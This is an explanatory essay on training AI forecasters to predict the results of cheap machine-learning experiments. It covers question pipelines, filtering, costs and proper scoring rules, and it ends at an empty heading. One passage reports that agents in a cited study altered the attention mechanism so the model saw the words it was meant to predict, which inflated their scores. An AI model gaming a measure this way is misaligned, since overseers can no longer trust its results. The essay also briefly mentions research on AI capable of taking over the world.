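# Training AI research judgment on predictions of cheap, small-scale experiments

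## Why make research questions out of small experiments?

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running and predicting their results. In machine learning, an experiment usually means changing how a model is built or trained, training it, and measuring whether it got better. Ideas for such changes are easy to come up with, and AI agents can now write the code for them, but the training run is slow. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) starts from this imbalance, in which every run on a poor idea displaces a run on a better one. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment gets more insight from the same hardware.

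Predicting results is only one part of research judgment, though probably the easiest to score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, treats prediction as a supporting skill. A researcher who knows how an experiment will come out can skip it and use the compute on one whose outcome is uncertain. Judgment also includes thinking of experiments and noticing when a result looks wrong, and a good forecaster could be bad at both.

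### A prediction as a training signal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a person or a program scores a model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores are called rewards. Developers like rewards that a computer can assign without human help, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training with such rewards is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because no human has to read each output, the model can practise on a very large number of problems.

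Research judgment does not obviously fit this scheme. There is no answer key for whether one project is more promising than another, and the nearest substitute is a senior researcher's opinion. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), a post by joshc, attributes a worry about such grading to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate safety research. The worry is that people who train an AI on research they cannot do themselves will teach it their own bad takes, and won't be able to tell because the output will look reasonable.

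Predictions about experiments can be scored without an answer key written in advance. A forecaster (the model that predicts) commits to a result, then somebody runs the experiment, and the measurement provides the answer. "Resolution" means both the time when the question is answered and the rule for answering it. The scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste, although taste still affects which experiments are chosen and what they measure.

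### One small example

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a small experiment. The task is to train a language model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its validation loss falls to 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. The starting code takes 35.9 minutes and the best human solution takes 2.1, which suggests how much good choices can matter even in an experiment this small.

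This is a research environment, meaning a fixed starting system, data, budget and measure for running experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) defines its environments similarly, by a model family, a model size, a training budget and a reference configuration with a known loss. An intervention is the change to the starting system that an experiment tests. The gain is how much the intervention changes the measured score relative to the starting system, so an intervention that brings the time down to 30.9 minutes has a gain of 5. A record stores the environment, the intervention and the measured gain. The question resolves when the loss first reaches 3.28 and the clock stops.

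Suppose a forecaster looks at four interventions before anyone runs them. The numbers here are invented.

| Intervention | Predicted gain (minutes) | Measured gain (minutes) | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate | +6 | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap the activation function | +3 | +5 | 2 | 1 |
| Halve the batch size | +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the warm-up phase | −4 | −6 | 4 | 4 |

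The forecasts miss by 2.5 minutes on average. For choosing between experiments, though, the order may matter more than the exact sizes, and rank correlation measures agreement between two orderings. Spearman's version takes the difference *d* between the predicted and the measured rank of each of *n* items and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for an unrelated one to 1 for an identical one. In the table, two items have swapped places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Despite this high score, a researcher with time for only one run would follow the forecast, raise the learning rate and save two minutes, when the best option would have saved five. The three-minute difference is the regret, which is the gain lost by not choosing the best available option.

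Real measurements also wobble. Training begins from random numbers, so the same code gives a slightly different time on each run, and if an agent writes the code then its choices vary too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) therefore sets the forecaster the task of predicting the middle of the range:

$$\hat{g} = M(E_\tau, a, H) \approx \mathrm{Median}_{s \sim E_\tau(\cdot \mid a)}\,[g_\tau(s)]$$

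Here *M* is the forecaster, *E* the environment for task *τ*, *a* the intervention and *H* the history of earlier records. Each run ends in a final state *s* with a gain *g*, and the forecaster's target is the median of those gains. A language model that makes this prediction in place of running the experiments is called a research world model. Even a perfect one would miss individual runs by some amount, called the noise floor. *TasteVal* estimated this amount by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds.

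### Three places to find questions

Published papers could supply research questions, since they already contain many interventions with measured results, and some researchers do train forecasters on them. But the number of papers is limited, and researchers seldom write up ideas that had no effect. Of the four interventions in the table, a paper would probably report the activation function and perhaps the learning rate, so a forecaster trained on such papers would learn to expect most interventions to work. A language model may also have seen the paper in training, in which case a correct answer would be evidence of memory rather than foresight. Using only papers published after the model's training data ends would fix this, but it would leave far fewer papers, and they would have to be replaced for each new model.

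Published work has another weakness as a guide to taste in the wider sense. *TastyBench* used citation counts as a proxy for the quality of a research idea, but citation counts depend on fashion and fame as well as good judgment.

Questions about future events, such as those that developers draw from the news, are safe from leakage because no model can have memorised the answers. But most take weeks or months to resolve, and few concern machine learning. AI developers would most like to predict the results of frontier-scale runs, meaning the largest they can afford. Each of these runs takes a long time, and a company does only a handful and has commercial reasons to keep the results secret. Buying more chips hardly increases the number of frontier runs, because developers tend to use the chips to make the largest run larger. A forecaster trained only on frontier runs would see too few results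 for anyone to tell its skill from luck.

The remaining source is experiments run specifically to make questions. If each experiment takes 35.9 minutes, one set of the necessary hardware completes about 40 a day, and 250 sets complete ten thousand. Existing collections vary widely in size. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* uses 288 ideas with measured outcomes, while *MLE-World* (2026) trained its forecaster on 497,056 training programs and their results. Human labour need not limit the number of experiments either. Anthropic has built teams of Claude agents that work in parallel in separate sandboxes, where they propose ideas, run experiments and share code and findings.

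Results from small experiments stay private until their owner releases them, so no model can have had access to them before then. The collection includes failures at the rate they occur. The owner can also test the same question in several environments or repeat an experiment to measure noise, which isn't possible with a collection of existing papers.

The word "unlimited" needs some care, because half a million programs provide fewer than half a million separate lessons if many are close relatives. One simple baseline in *MLE-World* copies the recorded result of a program's parent, the program from which it descends, and this comparison is only useful if relatives often behave alike. Small experiments are also suspect because of their size, even though it is what makes them plentiful.

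### Greenblatt's proposal

The idea of training AIs on experimental results in bulk appears in an exchange on the forum LessWrong, probably from early 2025, judging by the models its participants treat as new. The exchange grew out of a post by Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They asked whether a company could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. They put the probability that this is feasible at about 75%, assuming AIs come to dominate top human experts before 2040. If the supply of chips stays roughly fixed, so does the number of experiments that can be run, and progress then depends a good deal on how much an AI can learn from each one.

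*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a reply on that point, argues that the very best researchers seem to learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile of their profession, although their brains, genes and years of experience are nearly the same. If such small differences produce such a large gap, human brains are probably nowhere near the limit of research taste, and other kinds of mind could go much further. The reply then imagines a "Tastularity", in which an AI improves its own taste and each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

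The tenfold figure is a guess, qualified by a "maybe" in the comment. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that there is room to improve beyond human level, not how to do it.

Greenblatt wrote that training an AI to have very good taste might be "somewhat tricky" but did not seem that hard if one trained it on various prediction objectives. The AI would learn to predict experimental results, use its predictions to estimate each experiment's value of information (how much the result would improve later decisions), and skip the experiments whose results it was already certain of. A yes-or-no result that the AI puts at 50% carries one bit of information on average, while one that it puts at 99% carries about 0.08 bits. Skipping the second experiment makes sense only if the AI's predictions are well calibrated, because an overconfident AI would skip exactly those experiments that could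 have corrected it.

His main reason was that it is very hard to train humans to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large, whereas for AIs this is "relatively clean outcomes based feedback". A researcher who saw one result every working day would need about 40 years to see ten thousand, while the 250 sets of hardware described above could produce that many in a full day.

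He was much less sure about the size of the effect, and said he had no strong view of his own on it. He had been assuming that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly doubles the research labour AIs can supply. Allowing for better taste, he thought the factor might be nearer 2 to the power 1.3, or about 2.5. He also wrote of experiments "both small and large", so training on small ones alone is a narrower plan than his and needs an extra assumption.

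*Updates on 2025/1/25* (2025), an entry in an online research log, discusses an AI that is skilled at asking questions whose checkable answers would be as useful as possible for RL. The entry suggests that this skill is probably harder to build than the ability to answer questions, which is what Greenblatt's forecaster does. A month later, the post by joshc proposed training agents on research that people can grade, in the hope that the agents' good habits would carry over to research that people can't grade. It suggested several checks, including whether the agents make superhuman forecasts about data that their developers had held back.

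### What the sceptics say

In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a series of short posts, Ruthenis doubts that skills learned through RLVR generalise to other domains at all. On this view, RLVR works only where rewards are easy to verify, and it may even damage broader abilities. Ruthenis grants that machine learning research is itself easy to verify, but argues that training on it would produce a model that is superb at the kinds of improvement researchers make today, which is of little use if further progress needs another kind. This claim is about RL in general, and scoring a forecaster on unfamiliar experiments is a fairly direct way to test it.

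A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* reports a long-running disagreement with Greenblatt about whether RL on long tasks will generalise well from little data. Greenblatt thinks it probably will. The commenter thinks it won't, because long tasks are hard to train on without frequent feedback along the way, and the last decade's progress relied heavily on such feedback. Small experiments are appealing because they provide frequent feedback, but the months-long projects we ultimately care about still provide very little.

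Another objection, from a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that empirical work depends on conceptual work, because researchers are often not measuring what they think they are measuring. The commenter concludes that training on empirical feedback would produce a good researcher only by luck. This objection has little force in the example of the 124-million-parameter model, where the measure is elapsed time. It has much more force in alignment research, where a question such as "will this method lower the deception score?" can have a clear answer even if the score has nothing to do with deception.

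All of these doubts are about whether skill on the practice questions transfers to the real ones. Suppose the target experiment, the expensive one whose result somebody wants to know, is a training run a thousand times larger than the one in the table, where the new activation function saved five minutes. At that size, the function might still save time, make no difference, or slow training down. A forecaster that had only learned that such functions help would be wrong in the last two cases, while one that had learned why they help might predict all three correctly. Both could score the same on the cheap questions, so those scores alone can't show whether a model that predicts cheap experiments well has learned anything about expensive ones.

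## How is a supply of questions produced, step by step?

Turning small experiments into questions takes about eight steps. Someone chooses a starting system and a measure. An agent proposes an intervention and writes it down precisely, and a forecaster commits to a prediction. The experiment then runs, ideally more than once, and its result goes into a record. Finally, software removes near-duplicates and divides the records into a training set and a test set. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but the early choices limit what the forecaster can learn, and it learns nothing from many experiments that run without trouble.

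### Setting up an experiment

The builder of a research environment has to decide what the agent may not change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, agents may alter a model's architecture, training objective and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters). Everything else stays fixed, because otherwise an agent could improve the score by training for longer.

The measure may also need changing. The 124-million-parameter task from the previous section ends when the loss reaches 3.28, so bad interventions run for much longer than good ones, and some might never finish. For its search experiments, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* gave every run 25 minutes, so every question resolves on time, and scored each run by the reciprocal of its validation loss. It also locked the evaluation settings. During early development, agents had several times changed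 the model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on other parts of the text, in ways that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. If that leak had remained, the records would have listed those interventions as large gains, and a forecaster would have learned to recommend them.

The agent then needs changes to propose, which can come from a library. The library in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* consists of cards, each with a hypothesis, an expected effect, the evidence so far and a list of allowed settings. One card is about the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Its hypothesis is that lowering the final rate helps if the starting recipe ends with a rate above zero. In earlier runs, the change helped in all 15 trials on one family of models but in only 1 of 8 on another, whose recipe already lowered the rate to zero.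 A forecaster could learn from results like these when a change helps, which is more useful than knowing only that it usually does.

The other approach is to let the agent suggest anything, which risks repetition. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how a model that writes its own tasks tends to produce tidy, familiar ones, because it keeps sampling from what it already assigns high probability. Questions that look varied can also repeat each other in substance, a problem that *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) traces through earlier work. A library makes it easier to spread experiments over many kinds of change, but the forecaster then sees mostly the kinds that someone thought to include.

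The question "What happens if we raise the learning rate?" has more than one possible answer, because an agent could double the rate or raise it by one per cent. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* therefore defines an intervention as the actual change to the code or configuration. A description in words can also be enough if it's exact. When *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result whichever model wrote the code. Some of the exceptions left a real choice open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments.

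Questions about world events are harder to make precise than questions about experiments specified in exact code. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 rough questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rewrote each question with precise criteria and checked it for ambiguity. Only 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. From a hand-checked sample, the team estimated that about 4% of the remaining questions had no valid answer and that the automatic resolver got about 5% wrong. An experiment with a fixed code change and a locked measure avoids most of these problems, but the question then concerns one piece of code, including its bugs, and only indirectly the idea behind it.

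### Running it and keeping the result

The forecaster must make its prediction without direct or indirect access to the result. The prompt in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* omits everything recorded after the run and includes an instruction not to infer anything from the candidates' names or order. With these precautions, a stored result can still be used as a question for new forecasters long after the experiment has finished.

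Implementing the ideas is mostly automatic. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a language model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. The model can try up to twice to repair a version that can't be applied to the starting code, and the system uses the first version that can. A scheduler finds free graphics processors (GPUs), and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the logs. Checking that a change can be applied is a weak test, since the change can also run without correctly implementing the idea.

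Many runs fail, and the operator has to decide which failures to keep. *MLE-World* keeps crashes that the program caused, because a forecaster trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs the warning. It discards failures that the infrastructure caused, such as a lost network connection or two jobs competing for one GPU, because a forecaster couldn't predict them from the program.

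Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much of a gain could be luck. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* ran each starting system three times in the five environments that train ordinary text-predicting models. The scores had standard deviations between 0.0034 and 0.0057 bits per byte (the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better). Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times it. The interventions may also be noisier than the starting system. For example, a much higher learning rate could make training more erratic. *TasteVal* avoided this second problem by repeating the interventions themselves.

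Each record in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* includes the environment, the intervention, the gain, the raw measurements, the random seed and whether the run finished. Later researchers can use the raw measurements to ask a different question about the same experiment without rerunning it.

The last problem is near-duplicates, which agents produce in large numbers. *MLE-World* began with 757,186 program runs. Merging programs that differed only in comments or spacing left 602,741, and removing unusable runs, such as those with off-task programs or ambiguous scores, left 498,756. For its test set, the team drew 100 programs from each of 17 tasks, choosing only programs with no near-duplicate in the same task. To find near-duplicates, software replaced every variable name with a placeholder and looked for programs that shared at least 90% of their short code fragments. This method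 catches copied code but not programs that apply the same trick in quite different code.

What a test score measures also depends on how the operator splits the records. Every task in *MLE-World*'s test set also appears in its training set, so the score measures how well a model predicts the results of new programs on familiar tasks. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* holds out 10 of its 50 tasks entirely, and these differ from the training tasks in model size or training budget. The second kind of split is a more demanding test of research judgment, because researchers seldom have to judge a new idea in a setting already covered by hundreds of results.

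### What a question can ask

One experiment can answer several kinds of question. The examples below use the new activation function from the previous section.

| Form | Example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | How many minutes will it save? | How much different changes matter |
| Direction | Will it save any time at all? | Which changes help and which hurt |
| Better of two | Will it save more than halving the batch size? | Choosing between candidates |
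| Full program output | What will the program print, including any error? | How code fails, as well as how well it scores |
| Rest of a training curve | Given the loss so far, where will it end? | How training unfolds and when to stop a run |

The size of the gain is the most useful result to store, because direction and comparisons can both be derived from it. A question about direction is easier to answer and score, but its answer is unreliable when the gain is close to zero. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, many ideas changed the score so little that the sign may have depended on how the data was split.

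Comparison questions match the decision a researcher faces, which is choosing between ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models on pairs of research ideas with known benchmark results. A hundred interventions in one environment make 4,950 pairs, but these rest on only a hundred measurements, so one misleading result affects all 99 pairs that include it.

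Predicting the full output gives the forecaster much more to learn from each run. *MLE-World* predicts the type of error, if any, then the text the program prints, then the validation score. In a smaller trial, adding the error type and the score as separate fields raised the predicted text's agreement with the real output from 59.4% to 62.8%. A version that predicted the score without the text was slightly more precise but gave a score for fewer programs. However, much of what the forecaster learns is about programming errors, such as undefined variables, and recognizing these is a different skill from predicting that a training method won't work. In the test set, 1,094 of the 1,700 programs crashed.

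*Language Models as AI Research World Models* lists extrapolating a training curve, an older technique, among the forerunners of its own approach. A single run supplies many questions, because the operator can cut the curve at any point and ask the forecaster to predict the rest. But the first part of the run has to finish before the forecaster can predict anything, so the skill helps more with deciding whether to abandon an experiment than with choosing which one to run.

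### Which questions are worth keeping

A question teaches nothing if the forecaster already knows the answer. It also teaches nothing if nobody could know it. A simple model covers both cases. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of an intervention's true gain, with standard deviation *u*, and seed noise adds an error with standard deviation *σ* to each run. If both follow bell curves, *r* runs provide the following number of bits of information about the true gain:

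$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{r\,u^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When *u* is zero, there is nothing left to learn, so *I* is zero. *I* is also close to zero when the noise is much larger than the uncertainty. One run with *u* equal to *σ* provides half a bit. A yes-or-no result with a 50% chance of yes carries one bit about the result itself, even if the result is random and carries no information about the intervention.

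Settled questions also waste effort because of how common RL methods for language models work. These methods sample a group of answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) notes that such training learns only from differences within the group, so it learns nothing from a question when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Partial credit helps with the hard questions. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, rewarding completed subtasks cut the share of attempts that received no reward from 39% to about 22%. A question about the size of a gain can also offer partial credit, since one wrong forecast can be closer than another.

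The best-known system for producing questions of the right difficulty comes from programming. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play both proposer and solver. As proposer it writes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to get the output. As solver it then has to work out the output from the program and input, or a suitable input from the program and output, or the program from examples of both. The executor then checks the answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share *s* of the solver's attempts that succeed:

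$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a task is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and zero if it always or never succeeds. The only program the team supplied simply returns its input. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests.

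This is good evidence that a model can set itself useful questions, but with experiments the same reward would favor questions whose answers are random. A program that printed a random digit would leave the solver right about one time in ten and earn the proposer 0.9, close to the maximum. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. Training runs with different seeds hardly ever give identical results, so that check would reject nearly every experiment. A supplier of research questions has to compare the gain with the noise instead. The solve rate also can't be calculated until the answer is known, which means running the experiment first. Disagreement among several forecasts can be measured beforehand, but it can't distinguish a hard question from a random one either.

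Later work has tried to improve the proposer's reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would push the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In principle, a few expensive experiments could serve as the reference and steer the choice of cheap ones towards questions that matter. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a study that found self-made training stays stable only if someone controls what enters the training set and ties the reward to reality. Using measured results ties the reward to reality, but someone still has to control what enters the training set.

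*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which trains agents to predict the consequences of their actions in simulated households and customer service, removes most of the easy examples from its training data. The team first trained a pilot model on a tenth of the data and had it try every remaining example ten times. The pilot consistently did well on about 30% of the data, and the team kept each of those examples with a probability of one in ten.

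Filtering out questions that the forecaster predicted correctly distorts its probabilities if it is then trained on the rest. Suppose it gives 90% to a hundred outcomes and ninety of them happen. If the filter removes nine-tenths of the successes, nine successes and ten failures remain, and further training pushes the 90% forecasts down toward 47%. Giving each remaining success ten times the weight would correct this. Filtering on the forecasts alone, before the results are known, would avoid it.

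Balancing good and bad results raises the same issue. Of the 300 experiments in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, 114 produced a gain, so a forecaster that always predicted failure would be right 62% of the time. An operator can balance the results by discarding failures, but the forecaster will then be too optimistic about ordinary proposals. In half of all cases, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* instead asked for changes meant to worsen the score. This balances the proposals without filtering the results, but it includes ideas that no researcher would want to try.

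### Choosing experiments by surprise

Another approach looks for results that change the forecaster's beliefs. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) measures this with Bayesian surprise, the distance between a belief before and after seeing the evidence. The system explores existing data sets in fields such as biology and economics, so its experiments are statistical analyses rather than training runs. It asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs the analysis, gives the model the result and asks again. The two sets of answers define probability distributions for the belief before and after, and the result counts as surprising if the average belief crosses 50%.

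For example, if three of the model's ten answers are "true" beforehand, the method puts its average belief at 33%. If all ten are "true" afterwards, the method combines both sets and the average rises to 64%, which counts as a surprise. The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree and searches more in branches that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. Over 21 data sets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than simpler search methods. About two-thirds of the surprises that human experts reviewed also surprised the experts.

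Surprise is an attractive criterion for choosing a forecaster's training questions because it depends on that model's current predictions, so questions the model has settled drop out as it improves. It is less reliable when results are noisy. A lucky run can surprise a model that treats a single result as the true effect, and a search that rewards surprise will then return to the noisiest experiments. The remedy is to ask about the true gain over many seeds and to show the model how large the seed noise is, though the model still has to use that information properly.

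### An invented example with costs

The figures in this example are invented. An operator has 100 GPUs at 3 dollars an hour. Each run trains a small model on one GPU for 30 minutes and costs 1.50 dollars, so the cluster completes 4,800 runs a day for 7,200 dollars. The operator runs every intervention twice, so the cluster can test 2,400 interventions a day.

| Stage | Interventions left |
|---|---|
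| Agent proposes | 4,000 |
| Remove vague or impossible proposals | 3,700 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 3,300 |
| Thin out settled questions | 2,400 |
| Remove runs without a valid score | 2,160 |
| Keep only gains clearly different from zero | 1,080 |

To find settled questions, the operator collects ten forecasts for each of the 3,300 interventions. The ten forecasts are nearly the same for 1,000 interventions, and the operator keeps a random 100 of these in case the forecaster is confidently wrong.

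Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.004 in the loss. The operator has already run the starting system 16 times, so the error in a measured gain is the square root of 0.004²/2 + 0.004²/16, or 0.003. A gain within 0.006 of zero could easily have the wrong sign. Half of the 2,160 measured gains are in that range, and the operator uses them only for questions about size, where "almost no effect" is a valid answer. As a result, 54% of proposals yield a question about size and 27% yield a question about direction.

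If proposing and coding cost 30 cents for each of the 4,000 proposals, and each forecast costs one cent, the day costs 8,730 dollars, or about 4 dollars per question about size and 8 dollars per question about direction. Forecasts have to be this cheap for the filter to save money. At the prices in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, scoring a candidate with a leading model and a long history of records costs about 39 cents, so ten forecasts would cost more than the two runs they might save.

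Published experiments have cost far more than the invented ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* spent about $60,000 on its 300 experiments, or $200 each, because it trained larger models for longer. At that price, 2,160 questions would cost $432,000.

The operator could also get more information from the same number of runs by repeating fewer interventions. If the forecaster's uncertainty about a typical gain is 0.006, the formula above gives 0.85 bits for one run and 1.23 for two, ignoring the small error in the starting score. Running 4,800 different interventions once each would therefore yield nearly 40% more information than running 2,400 twice each, provided the agent can think of that many distinct ideas. So single runs are better for the training set, but repeats are worthwhile in the test set, where the operator needs to know how much of the remaining error comes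 from the forecaster and how much from noise.

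## How is a prediction turned into a reward, and how can the reward be gamed?

When an experiment finishes, the operator must turn the forecast and the measurement into one number that RL can increase. The simplest method gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is how developers train models on mathematics. This method doesn't suit uncertain questions. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, explains why. The expected reward is the probability that the model puts on the correct option, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, and a forecaster that is 70% sure would learn to act as though it were certain.

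### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, every other statement does worse. If a forecaster believes that the outcome *Y* follows the distribution *q*, a strictly proper score *S* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(q,Y)] > \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(p,Y)] \quad \text{for every } p \neq q$$

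The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the new activation function saves time. The Brier score is 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so RL uses the negative of the score as the reward. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In this example, it is −0.36 if the function saves time and −1.20 if it doesn't.

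The table shows what a forecaster with a true belief of 70% can expect from four different statements.

| Stated probability | Probability on the right answer (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.250 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.294 | −1.39 |

When an outcome has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets the best expected score under both proper scores, the Brier score and the log score. If the reward is simply the probability placed on the right answer, the expected reward keeps rising as the forecast is exaggerated toward 100%. The log score punishes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. It has no lower limit, so one wrong forecast made with complete certainty could outweigh all the others in a batch. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events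 (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, 2026), by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score, perhaps because it is bounded.

Developers can also put a floor under the log score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ALPHABET*, a method for training forecasting agents, by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. They prove that the floored score isn't proper, because a forecaster that believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance does slightly better by stating zero. The effect is negligible for most experiments, but it would matter for questions about rare failures.

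### Scoring the size of a gain

The obvious penalty for a numerical forecast is its absolute error. Suppose an intervention has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of saving ten minutes. A guess of *x* minutes has an expected error of 0.6*x* + 0.4(10 − *x*), or 4 + 0.2*x*, so the best guess is zero, the median, even though the mean saving is four minutes. Raising a guess slightly moves it closer to the outcomes above it and further from those below, which helps until half the probability lies on each side. Under squared error, the best guess would be the mean of four minutes.

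Absolute error suits a research world model whose target is the median gain, but choosing experiments by their median gain can miss the best ones. A researcher who can discard failures would want to try an idea with a 40% chance of saving ten minutes, but a median forecast of "no effect" would rank it the same as an idea that never works.

Quantile loss lets the forecaster describe the upside as well. To ask for the value that the gain has a probability *τ* of staying below, the operator charges different prices for guessing too low and too high:

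$$L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

Suppose the forecaster puts its 90% quantile at eight minutes. A measured gain of five minutes gives a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a gain of twelve minutes gives a loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. When *τ* is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting agents that learn from daily news, scores numerical forecasts with the weighted interval score, which combines losses of this kind.

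The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution at once. If *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the gain is at most *x*, and *y* is the measured gain, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for the question "is the gain at most *x*?" over every *x*. If the measured gain is five minutes, a forecaster that put half its probability on two minutes and half on six has a CRPS of 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1 minute. One that was certain of two minutes has a worse score, 3 minutes. The score is in the units of the measurement, and changing from minutes to a logarithmic scale can change which of two forecasters scores better, so the operator has to choose the scale before looking at the scores.

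### Pooling questions from different environments

An error of 0.005 is tiny in minutes and large in bits per byte. If an operator simply adds such errors together, the environment with the biggest numbers will dominate the training. One solution is to measure each forecaster against a simple baseline and against the noise floor:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{forecaster}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{noise}}}$$

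Each *E* is an average error over the whole environment. The baseline might always predict the average past gain, or copy the result of the most similar earlier run. A skill of 0 means the predictions are no better than the baseline's, and a skill of 1 means they are as good as the noise allows.

In one hypothetical environment, the baseline error is 4 minutes, the forecaster's error is 2.5 minutes and the noise error is 1 minute. In another, they are 0.010, 0.007 and 0.004 bits per byte. Skill is 0.5 in both, because the forecaster removed half of the avoidable error. If skill were calculated without the noise error, it would be 0.38 in the first environment and 0.30 in the second. When the noise error is close to the baseline error, small mistakes in estimating the noise change the skill greatly. The forecaster can learn little from such an environment anyway, so the operator may as well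 drop it.

The choice of baseline also affects how impressive a result looks. Mantic's scale gives 0 for answering 50% to everything and 100 for perfect foresight. On its test questions, a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, which is a rise from 21% to 30% of the possible improvement over the constant forecast.

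For training, the operator can subtract the baseline's loss on each question from the forecast's loss and divide the result by a constant for the environment. Neither step changes which forecast is best, as long as the operator fixes the constant before seeing the results. Dividing by the baseline's error on the same question would be a mistake, because that error depends on the outcome and can be almost zero by chance.

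Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL algorithm, has a very similar flaw. Like the other methods mentioned earlier, it compares each answer's reward with its group's average, but it also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) showed that this division makes forecasters overconfident on yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more options, where the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability between options.

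Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts cluster around 80%. The Brier rewards vary four times as much between samples if the event fails to happen as they do if it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives failures a quarter of their proper relative weight. By their formula, training then pulls the forecasts towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the imbalance is greater and training pulls them towards 98%.

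Leaving out the division fixes this. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without it, under both the Brier and the log score. The division steadily worsened both scores but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### What this training has achieved on world events

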